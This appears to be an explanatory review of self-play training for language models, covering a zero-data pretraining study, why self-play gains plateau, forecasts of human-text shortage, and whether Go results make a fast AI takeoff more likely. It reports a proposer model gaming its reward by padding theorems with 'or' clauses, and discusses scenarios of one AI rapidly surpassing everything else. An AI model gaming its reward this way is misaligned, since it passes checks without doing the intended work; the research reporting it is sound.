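Suppose the learner has two weights with step sizes of 1. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 0.3 and the second has not moved. An output with slopes of −2 and 0 earns 0.6, because training on it would push the first weight further the same way. An output with slopes of 0 and −2 earns nothing, because training on it would move only the second weight. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly earns almost nothing, because its slopes are near zero. Random bytes should also earn little, because they don't push the weights in any consistent direction.

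### What the zero-data experiment found

The researchers tested the learner on web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA, code and formal proofs without training it on any of them. As they spent more computing on self-play, the loss followed the curve

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss in bits per byte, C is the compute used, and E is a floor that more compute cannot lower. A larger α means the loss approaches the floor faster. The last column gives published values for models trained directly on each kind of data.

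| Test data | α with self-play | α with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Small photographs | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit sound | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With an α of 0.123, ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the remaining distance to the floor, and halving that distance takes about 280 times as much. The values are not very precise. The two values for photographs come from different ways of arranging the same images as bytes.

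A similar α does not mean similar ability, because the floor can be much higher for a model that has never seen the data. In a smaller test, networks with a million weights reached 5.34 bits per byte on web text after self-play. Guessing every byte with equal probability would give 8 bits, so the networks had learned something about text. But they were still poor at predicting it. The language model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved on real text needed only 3.40 bits per byte, although on a different sample.

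Comparisons with random programs help show where the improvement came from. When the learner trained on random programs in the same language, with no generator learning which ones were useful, its loss fell much more slowly as compute increased. In the million-weight test, its loss on web text fell only to 7.75. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found some that produced arithmetic sequences, but none that produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. Across the self-play runs, generators had written programs for all four of those missing types by round 512, at about 1,000 new programs per round.

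In the second comparison, the learner trained on strings from randomly invented grammars, which have nested structure like that of sentences. Training on these strings worked better than self-play for text and code, but self-play did much better on images, music and speech, which the grammars did not suit. People who know a subject's structure can still design better training data for it than this generator found.

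The generator's output also improved during training. When the researchers trained fresh networks on programs from different stages, the later programs had higher epiplexity and led to lower loss on real text, sound and images.

The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It learned to reverse strings and look up values in a list with nearly 100% accuracy. When adding two numbers, it began to get the low-order binary digits right after about four examples and the high-order ones by about eight. Networks trained on grammars did well only at looking up values.

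Self-play can also prepare a network for ordinary training. After self-play, a network with 24.4 million weights processed 320 million bytes of sound recordings before it stopped improving, while one that started from random weights processed 496 million. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These totals include repeated passes over the same recordings or images, so the experiment shows that the network learned faster, but not that it could learn from a smaller collection. The totals also exclude the self-play itself, and the gap between the two networks' losses had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

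All these networks had fewer than 25 million weights, while the model in the SPADE experiments had 30 billion, at least 1,200 times as many. Despite the "zero data" in the title, real data influenced the design, because the researchers chose the training settings by measuring loss on web text and DNA. That data never directly changed the weights. The researchers chose the reward after trying several at small scale. Someone with the same networks and program language but no real data to test on might have chosen worse settings.

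### Universal structure and contingent facts

Why would predicting the output of tiny programs help with photographs or English? *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* explains it by separating two kinds of information. Universal structure includes patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occur in many kinds of data. Contingent information consists of facts that could have been otherwise, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of a country. The paper adds both to a standard formula for a model's loss:

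L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + G/D_u^γ

N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. A, B and G are constants, and the exponents set how quickly each term shrinks. Training on natural text increases both D_c and D_u, while self-play increases only D_u, so under self-play the loss falls toward a floor that includes the whole B term.

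This explains why the loss can keep falling without real data and why it should stop at a higher level. The researchers cautiously suggest that much of the benefit of ordinary training may also come from universal structure, since α was often similar in both cases. That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the formula is built on the division into two kinds of information, and nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately. The formula also can't be taken literally for a model with no contingent information, because the B term would be infinite, though the learner presumably gets a little from the bytes it has just read.

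### A theorem, a drug and a person's preferences

Mathematics is the best case for the claim that a model can learn more from self-play than its data contain. The axioms determine which statements have proofs, and a proof checker can confirm each proof, so more computing can produce more mathematical knowledge without new measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a proof checker to find proofs that were not in its training data. Finding a long proof may still take too much computing, and checking a proof doesn't show whether anyone would care about the result.

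A drug's effect is different because it depends on how real bodies respond. A model could have the same training data, rules and random seed in two possible worlds, one where the drug works and one where it fails. Self-play would run identically in both, so the model would reach the same conclusion in both and be wrong in one. To find out whether the drug works, someone has to give it to patients or observe something else that differs between the two worlds.

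Existing data may narrow the possibilities a great deal. Thousands of published experiments might together imply that a drug will damage the liver, even if nobody has noticed, and a model that reasons well could work this out. Finzi and colleagues also raise the possibility that synthetic data could replace all natural data, if a large enough computer could in principle simulate the processes that produce it. But the simulation would need the right laws and starting conditions, which people learn by measurement. For example, if a chemistry simulator omits a liver reaction that nobody has discovered, that reaction will be missing from every simulated patient.

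A person's preferences are also contingent, though self-play could help a model discover them. Suppose someone wants one of 1,024 equally likely holidays and will answer only yes-or-no questions. A beginner who names the holidays one by one needs about 512 questions on average. By practicing against a simulated customer, a model could learn to halve the possibilities with each question and need only ten. Further practice cannot get the average below ten, because the choice contains ten bits of information that only this person can supply.

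Many useful tasks mix the two kinds of information. In programming, for example, a model can practice writing code that meets a specification by itself, but it can't learn that way whether the specification fits what the customer wants. Self-play should therefore help most where rules determine the result, and elsewhere it may reduce how much a model has to observe. The zero-data learner's ability to learn tasks from a few examples is early evidence for this second benefit, but only for very simple tasks.

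### When will human text run short?

In the Epoch AI study *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 English words. The estimate accounts for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. They give an 80% chance that language models will fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032.

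The date when the stock runs out depends on how developers train. For a given amount of computing, about 20 tokens per weight gives the best results, but many developers train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run afterward. If they use five times that ratio, the stock lasts until 2027 in this forecast instead of 2028. Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so three more doublings would use up nearly all of the estimated stock.

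Earlier forecasts were too pessimistic. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, which made the supply of good text about five times larger. They also found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

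Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the range of 2026 to 2032 but notes that some leading researchers say the best text has already run out. New human writing is also harder to identify. According to one analysis the report cites, AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

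Better training methods could delay the shortage. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the computing used for initial training grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. In small experiments, its methods got as much from 200 million tokens as a standard method would get from about 1 billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random parts of the text during some of the training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

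At 20 tokens per weight, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing, so it doubles every year if computing grows fourfold a year. A fivefold saving in text would then postpone the shortage by a little over two years, and a 1.3-fold saving by four or five months, if the savings hold for models far larger than the ones tested.

Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence yet that synthetic data can fully replace real data in initial training. Mixing the two can speed up training by a factor of five to ten, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Synthetic data works better in later training, including reinforcement learning, where most self-play for language models takes place.

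AI developers that run out of public text would still have other human knowledge to collect. Will Depue's essay *A Stargate for Data* points out that much of what people know about their work exists only inside organizations or in their heads, and that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data nobody has recorded. Depue estimates that AI developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects total spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Self-play could reduce the need to buy mathematics and coding problems, but knowledge of a hospital's undocumented procedures would still have to come from its staff.

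## Why do self-play gains in language models level off?

Language models trained by self-play usually improve for a few rounds, level off and then get worse. Researchers have found several causes, including wrong answers that the solver treats as right, proposers that exploit their reward, and a loss of variety in tasks and solutions. Most remedies only delay the decline, although one system kept improving in formal mathematics for about 200 rounds.

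### Gains that rise, flatten and fall

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds with each of six methods and tested it on competition mathematics. Two of the methods, STaR and SPIN, are older than the proposer and solver loop. STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions, and SPIN trains it to distinguish human-written answers from its own.

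| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic proposer and solver loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% |

The paper's main text calls the first run R-Zero, but its appendices describe that run as a simplified loop that checked answers against the correct ones. R-Zero relies on majority votes instead.

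Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they used a Llama model and when they switched from mathematics to programming. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) also leveled off, peaking within about 50 training steps and then gaining little or nothing.

Larger models seem to improve for longer before their performance declines. In R-Zero experiments, Huang and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after 15 training steps and one with 4 billion after 45. The larger model's average mathematics score then fell from 49.1 to 46.5 over the next 15 steps. The researchers concluded that size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, though the largest model in this experiment had 4 billion weights. The smallest model still kept some of its gains, ending at 25.2 compared with 16.8 at the start.

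### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues wanted a warning that would come before accuracy fell. They take a small language model, train it on the questions and answers from the previous round, and measure how well it predicts those from the new round. For any text,

cost = the average, over its words or parts of words, of −log(the probability the small model gave it)

The learnable information gain of round t is then

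Cₜ = (average cost of round t's texts) − (average cost of round t − 1's texts)

Suppose the small model's average loss is 1.0 on the old round and 1.3 on the new one. The gain is 0.3, so the new round contains patterns that the old one does not. If the two rounds contain the same mix of texts, the gain is zero.

In the basic loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues set an alarm to go off when the gain dropped below a tenth of its first value, and in all six methods it went off one to four rounds before the peak. Four other signals, including variety of wording, gave no clear warning in the basic loop.

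The measure detects novelty whether or not it is useful, so a round of scrambled text would score highly. The alarm also came too late, two rounds after the peak, when the researchers switched a run from mathematics to programming but kept the small model trained on mathematics. Retraining the small model on programming fixed this. The measure is therefore better evidence that a loop has started repeating itself than an explanation of why.

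### Wrong answers that win the vote

R-Zero's majority votes can reinforce the solver's mistakes. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that once the solver settles on a false consensus, faulty tasks earn more reward than sound ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Giving the proposer correct answers made training collapse faster when the solver was still rewarded for agreement. The filter that decides which tasks enter training mattered more than the reward, and removing it caused an irreversible collapse.

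Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that filtering the questions matters. R-Zero discards questions on which the solver's answers agree too little or too much. Without this filter, R-Zero's average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the answers a model generated for itself became more accurate over three rounds of training. With the same method, Yu and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further training helped little or did harm. They suggest that errors in the model's own answers had built up.

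However, wrong votes can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' basic loop used correct answers and still had the steepest decline of the six.

### Proposers that exploit their reward

A proposer earns reward for tasks of suitable difficulty, but difficult tasks are not always useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this problem in Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof uses. They gave 3,323 theorems to a model with 7 billion weights to prove. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one for practice.

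The researchers also added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. If the solver proved a practice theorem in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward was

(1 − s) × the Guide's score

The reward was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

Without the Guide, the proposer learned to exploit the first factor. By late in training, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original ones, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving "A or B" requires proving only one of them, so a proposer can add clauses without making the theorem unprovable. The solver got more usable practice but proved fewer of the original theorems. The proof checker worked perfectly throughout, so a reliable verifier doesn't stop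 a proposer from writing pointless tasks.

To estimate where each run would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

share proved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts the model has generated, R₀ is the share proved at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the number of attempts at which the run is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1% by which the estimate varied when the researchers randomly dropped half the data points. Although the exploitation was conspicuous, it seems to have lowered the ceiling much less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests.

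Tying practice to real goals probably mattered more. When the researchers removed the Guide and stopped showing the proposer the unproved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. *GASP*, which describes a self-play system for programming, similarly argues that not every hard problem helps a model learn something useful. The system therefore steers its proposer with difficult questions from real data.

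### Tasks that only look different

A proposer can also keep generating the same problem in new words. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same equations as one about vehicles and their wheels. R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording within a single batch, so it misses reworded problems and repeats of questions from earlier rounds.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds. The share of new questions that repeated an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% during training. R-Zero's own penalty for repetition fell over the same period, which wrongly suggested that variety was improving.

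The R-Diverse system stores past questions and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To detect questions that have only been reworded, it first translates each question into a short program that solves it, replacing names such as "apples" with variables. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. After five rounds, R-Diverse averaged 52.6 in mathematics, while R-Zero had peaked at 49.1 and then dropped to 42.9, close to its starting score.

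The solver's answers can also lose variety. Bailey and colleagues tried a standard training method that made their solver answer nearly the same way every time. It then proved most practice theorems in all of its attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward for either result, so it stopped learning. Keeping the proposer fixed avoids this problem, but the solver soon learns to prove everything that a fixed proposer tends to write.

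### When checking is no easier than solving

Language-model self-play usually works like an automatic curriculum, not a zero-sum game, as Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in slides for their paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. A better solver therefore doesn't guarantee better tasks or better judgments.

The paper argues that self-play works as long as writing and checking tasks is easier than solving them, because a model can train a solver that is better than its own judgment. This difference in difficulty disappears as the solver improves. Progress then continues only if the proposer and verifier improve too, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't ensure. J-Zero, which kept improving while it trained its own judge, fits this account.

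Liu and colleagues tested part of their argument by running self-play on programming tasks like those in Absolute Zero and measuring the tasks' epiplexity, which is how much structure a limited learner can get from data. Epiplexity fluctuated widely from round to round instead of rising, which suggests that rewarding tasks for being suitably difficult does not reliably produce new things to learn. But the experiments were small, and epiplexity is a new measure.

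A closing gap between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to judge them is most plausible as an explanation where the model judges its own work. It can't explain a plateau in Lean, where a separate program checks the proofs and doesn't become less accurate.

### Training on one's own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on text that models generated. Rare outputs usually disappear first. Suppose a model solves a problem with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and the choice depends on a single word. Developers often sample answers at a "temperature" below 1, which favors likely words. Wang and colleagues used 0.7, which would reduce method B's share from 10% to about 4%. If a model learned to imitate those answers exactly and was sampled the same way, it would choose B about 1% of the time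 in the next round.

They looked for this kind of narrowing in the basic loop by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 problems.

| Measure | Round 2 | Round 4, the peak | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 41.6% | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Correct at least once in eight attempts | 73.8% | 75.4% | 55.6% |
| Different correct approaches per problem | 2.70 | 2.64 | 1.41 |

The model had lost nearly half of its correct approaches by the end. This narrowing alone would not necessarily lower the single-attempt score in the first row, since a model that always used its best approach could score higher. The fall to 28.9% means the model also became less likely to choose a correct approach, and the experiment doesn't establish why.

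Earlier research that Wang and colleagues review found that mixing in real data, or keeping it as generated data accumulates, can prevent collapse.

### How much the remedies help

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Guide that judges tasks | Estimated ceiling in Lean | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Diversity rewards | Mathematics average after five rounds | 42.9 | 52.6 |
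| Stopping when little is new | Average accuracy over six methods | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Outside questions after stopping | Mathematics average | 53.6 | 55.7 |

The gain from diversity rewards looks larger than it is, because a developer could keep R-Zero's best version. That version scores 49.1, and R-Diverse's best scores 52.6, a gain of 3.5 points. Diversity rewards also don't prevent a later decline. R-Diverse was still improving when Li and colleagues stopped after five rounds, but in a longer test by Wang and colleagues, it peaked in round 8 and then lost more than four points.

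Stopping early preserves gains without adding to them. Stopping each run once Wang and colleagues' measure had stayed low for two rounds in a row produced the average of 46.3%. Using accuracy on a separate set of problems to decide when to stop worked slightly better, at 47.0%, but it requires problems with known answers.

The Guide also needed human help. Bailey and colleagues noted flaws in the proposer's theorems during a long test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. They kept the Guide fixed during training, but they expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns.

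SPADE's dependence on human documents suggests that adding fresh material addresses the problem more directly. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes a system that shows its proposer a few human-written examples and also trains the solver on human tasks. *Agent0* (2025) argues that a closed loop cannot get past the model's own knowledge, and that outside tools can help in a similar way.

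*RemoteZero* (2026) offers a more direct test, using a related form of self-training on satellite images. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds but was leveling off. The researchers then repeatedly doubled the number of questions and concluded that the plateau came mainly from the fixed supply of questions, not from a limit of the method.

Larger models are a less certain remedy. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the model more weights or more time to reason as training goes on, so that it can learn more complex tasks. But in their experiments, the epiplexity of a fixed set of tasks rose with the solver's size and then fell, possibly because the largest solvers memorized the tasks.

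### New skills or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a language model anything new. The usual test compares pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, with pass@k, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for a large k, the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

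Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training mostly sharpens lines of reasoning the original model could already produce. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. In their basic loop, the chance of success in eight attempts rose by only 1.6 points between round 2 and the peak, then fell by almost 20. But single-attempt accuracy didn't hold up either, as it should have if training only sharpened existing reasoning and reduced variety.

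Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, found that models became more reliable and also learned to solve problems that they had failed even with many attempts. The new solutions came mainly from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own successful answers.

Bailey and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that self-play can produce new skills. Ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of their theorems in 4 million attempts. Self-play with the Guide proved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts, with steady progress from the start. As the solver got closer to proving a target theorem, it also had more usable practice theorems for that target, as we would expect if the practice theorems served as stepping stones.

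After about 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights, nearly a hundred times as many as its own. The comparison favors self-play, because the larger model had four attempts at each theorem and the smaller one had roughly 1,600 during training. The score also counts any theorem proved at least once during training, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on new theorems.

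Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a test with a thousand attempts will almost certainly record it as unsolved. If self-play then raises the success rate to one in two, it has arguably sharpened an existing ability, but for anyone using the model the ability is new. On present evidence, short self-play runs without outside goals mostly sharpen existing abilities, while training with intermediate problems and a reliable checker can lead a model to solutions it would almost never have found by itself.

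### A limit of principle or of present methods?

Wang and colleagues offer an argument for a limit of principle. If X is the ability the model is trying to acquire and Pₜ is the model in round t, then a closed loop obeys

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

so a new round cannot contain more information about X than the model already had. This is the data processing inequality again, and it still leaves a model free to work out consequences of what it knows. The inequality also applies only if no signal comes from outside, and a proof checker or a set of correct answers is such a signal. Their basic loop used correct answers, so the inequality cannot explain why that loop declined.

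The inequality limits a model that judges itself by majority vote, with no documents, tools or checker, but most of the plateaus in these experiments came much earlier than it would require. Researchers shifted the plateaus by changing the reward, the filter, the solver's training method or the supply of questions, which suggests that faults in present methods caused them. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about how long self-play could keep improving the largest models.

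Even so, nobody has shown that fixing these faults would make the gains continue indefinitely. Bailey and colleagues' best run still had an estimated ceiling of 67%. Some of the remaining theorems may be impossible to prove because of translation errors, although the researchers tried to remove those. The rest may need a better Guide, a larger model or ideas that self-play does not produce.

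## Do the Go results make a very fast rise of general AI more likely?

The Go results make a fast takeoff somewhat more likely, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and kept improving after it had passed the best players. But unlike most human work, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a self-play program doesn't learn faster as it gets better at its game. Whether general AI could make very large gains within months therefore depends more on how much AI systems speed up AI research, and recent evidence suggests that they already speed it up considerably.

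### The argument in four steps

The argument from Go to a fast takeoff has four premises:

1. Self-play lets a system learn without human examples, so the supply of human data stops limiting it.
2. Its gains come quickly, over days or weeks.
3. Human level is no barrier, so a system that reaches it will soon go far beyond it.
4. Something similar will work in broad domains, such as scientific research or running a company.

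If all four are true, a general AI that learned this way could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days to months.

Go best supports the claim that human level is no barrier to AI. AlphaGo Zero went straight past the best human players because nothing in its training depended on how well people play. The claim that AI can learn without human data holds for games and partly for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. Self-play cannot supply facts that the rules don't determine, however much computing it uses.

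The speed of the gains is harder to carry over to other subjects. A game of Go took AlphaGo Zero about 80 seconds in training, and DeepMind ran many games at once. A serious human player might play 44,000 games in a lifetime, according to a rough estimate by a reader of *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, more than 100 times as many. If a system needed 4.9 million attempts in a subject where each attempt is a day-long laboratory experiment, it would take more than 13 years, even with 1,000 experiments running at all times. A general AI might learn much more from each experiment than AlphaGo Zero did from each game, but the Go results give no reason to expect that.

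Most of the disagreement is about whether the method will work in broad domains.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began debating "foom" in 2008, a rapid rise in which one AI system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. Yudkowsky thought this could take weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected fast growth, but spread across an economy of AI systems and companies that trade with each other.

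Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge in each field would prevent rapid gains, and strong AI would need specialized parts from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it around a single network. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky pointed out that this happened without recursive self-improvement, which had been the main basis of his argument for sudden gains.

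He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, with nothing to discover outside the board. He answered that people still took centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone who relies on this objection must assume that the world contains facts that even a very fast learner could not absorb quickly, although people teach each other such facts all the time.

One reader replied that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China cannot work out facts about it without hearing or reading them, whereas everything a Go player needs is on the board. This is a good reason to doubt that self-play alone could produce general knowledge. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because a language model can be trained in months on more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

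Hanson accepted that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Such tools beat people at many specific tasks, but he argued that most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and that managing this complexity is the hard part. He therefore considered the discovery of one more tool weak evidence of how close anyone is to general ability. He thought strong, broad systems such as the human brain, which he regarded as complex, would be better evidence.

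His reply explains why success at Go need not lead to success at everything else. But AlphaGo Zero also replaced many hand-built parts of earlier programs with one network, which is at least weak evidence that a simple tool can do work that used to need a complicated combination of tools. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested watching whether AI systems keep getting more capable without getting more complex.

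Language models have done roughly that. In a 2020 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and beat many specialized programs without extra training for each task. Hanson had estimated in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long. But GPT-3 got its breadth by imitating human text, so it is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view of simple methods than for an argument based on self-play. Kokotajlo later estimated that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of its competitors.

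*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013, and finds that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike, so that improvements to one system would help others. He also put more emphasis on hardware, while Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

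If improvements spread easily and need enormous amounts of hardware, it will be hard for a single system to get far ahead of the others. That makes Yudkowsky's local version of a takeoff less likely. A whole industry could still go from human-level to far superhuman AI within months.

### Could the AlphaGo Zero loop work without a game?

Paul Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, suggested one way to extend the loop beyond games. He described AlphaGo Zero as a weak policy, which is the network's first guess at a move, and a tree search that amplifies it. In other subjects, a different process could replace tree search. For example, a question-answering system could break a hard question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results. It could then learn to give the combined answer in one step, and use that better first guess to tackle harder questions.

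Christiano proposed this mainly as a way to build AI that stays safe as it gets stronger. The proposal also describes how a general system might improve by thinking longer and learning from the result. A reader identified its main weakness, which is that a system that only combines its own answers has nothing like a game result to correct it. In Go, somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the result always corrects the network's estimates. Someone who replied accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

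In the J-Zero experiments with language models, splitting a task into parts usually helped only after a few rounds of training. Amplification can therefore work on open-ended tasks, but only once the model is good enough at the parts.

### Are environments the bottleneck?

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two hypotheses about what a system would have to train on to become generally intelligent. If "easy paths" are common, training in any of many different environments will lead to general intelligence. If only "hard paths" exist, such environments are rare, and most training will produce narrow skills.

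Ngo took the hard-paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers once thought that chess, Go and StarCraft required general intelligence, but programs mastered all three without it. Neural networks are very good at learning exactly what their training rewards. The fact that humans evolved general intelligence does not settle whether the hypothesis is true, because only a species that had evolved it could ask the question.

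Ngo offered a thought experiment in which every animal could have as many brain cells as a human, without any added weight or energy use, and evolved for another hundred million years. He expected most species to get better at what they already do without ever reaching advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to need language, and others have no hands for using complex tools. If he was right, general intelligence depends on features of the environment that AI developers might have trouble identifying and building.

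A reader objected that a shortage of environments was not what held researchers back, since nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator and there were still plenty of video games that programs could not play well. Ngo answered that this concerned progress on existing tests, whereas he wanted to know whether different environments would bring general AI closer. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

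GPT-3 appeared around the same time, and Ngo agreed it was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Predicting human text produced fairly general abilities, although nobody had designed the text for that purpose. The breadth of today's AI systems therefore came mostly from human data, which self-play is supposed to make unnecessary.

The question has returned now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models. Liu and colleagues, who built SPADE, regard the supply of training environments as the main bottleneck. If that is right, better environments might bring a burst of progress. In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research mostly dismisses the argument that better environments will push progress above its existing trend. Companies have been improving their environments for some time, so the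 trend probably already includes much of the benefit. The existing trend is still fast. Extended for three years, it implied AI systems that could complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

### Open-ended learning

A general system would also need new problems that do not run out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined this property in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

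- It is novel, so for any T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- It is learnable, so seeing more of its history always reduces the error.

A television showing random noise fails because the observer soon learns the overall pattern and nothing new follows. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because watching one channel does not help the observer predict the next.

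By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human observers. People could improve by studying its games, yet it kept finding strategies that beat them. But Hughes and colleagues say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself discover new science that combines ideas from different fields. The rules of Go made the search manageable, and people found the results interesting largely because humans had invented the game.

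Systems trained on a broader range of tasks have kept improving for longer, but their progress still levels off. AdA, a 2023 agent from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network, and note that increasing either helped. So a large number of tasks does not guarantee lasting progress if the tasks are variations on the same few ideas.

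Hughes and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic. Language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting, so they could steer an open-ended search toward useful discoveries. The researchers thought only a few steps might remain before someone built such a system. Such a system would make the last premise of the argument from Go more plausible, but it would reintroduce human data.

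### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the most prominent recent case for extending the method. They argued that AI systems would soon learn mostly from their own experience and much less from human data. Their proposed agents would act over months or years and get rewards from measurable results in the world. A health assistant's rewards might be based on a person's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor's on exam results.

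Silver and Sutton also objected to relying on synthetic data. A system that keeps improving will soon have learned all it can from a fixed procedure for generating data, so the data has to improve along with the system. Self-play partly meets this requirement because the opponent or task-setter learns too. In language models, however, the task-setter can draw only on what it has already learned, and such training has often leveled off after a few rounds. In a 2025 interview, Sutton argued more broadly that systems should learn from experience because the world is too large for anyone to teach them in advance everything they will need in a particular job.

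These ideas make it more plausible that reinforcement learning will work outside games, but they weaken the argument for a very fast rise. An AI tutor has to wait for the exam, and an AI health assistant has to wait for the patient's condition to change. Millions of copies could collect experience at once, which would shorten the wait in some fields but would not help much where a single result takes years.

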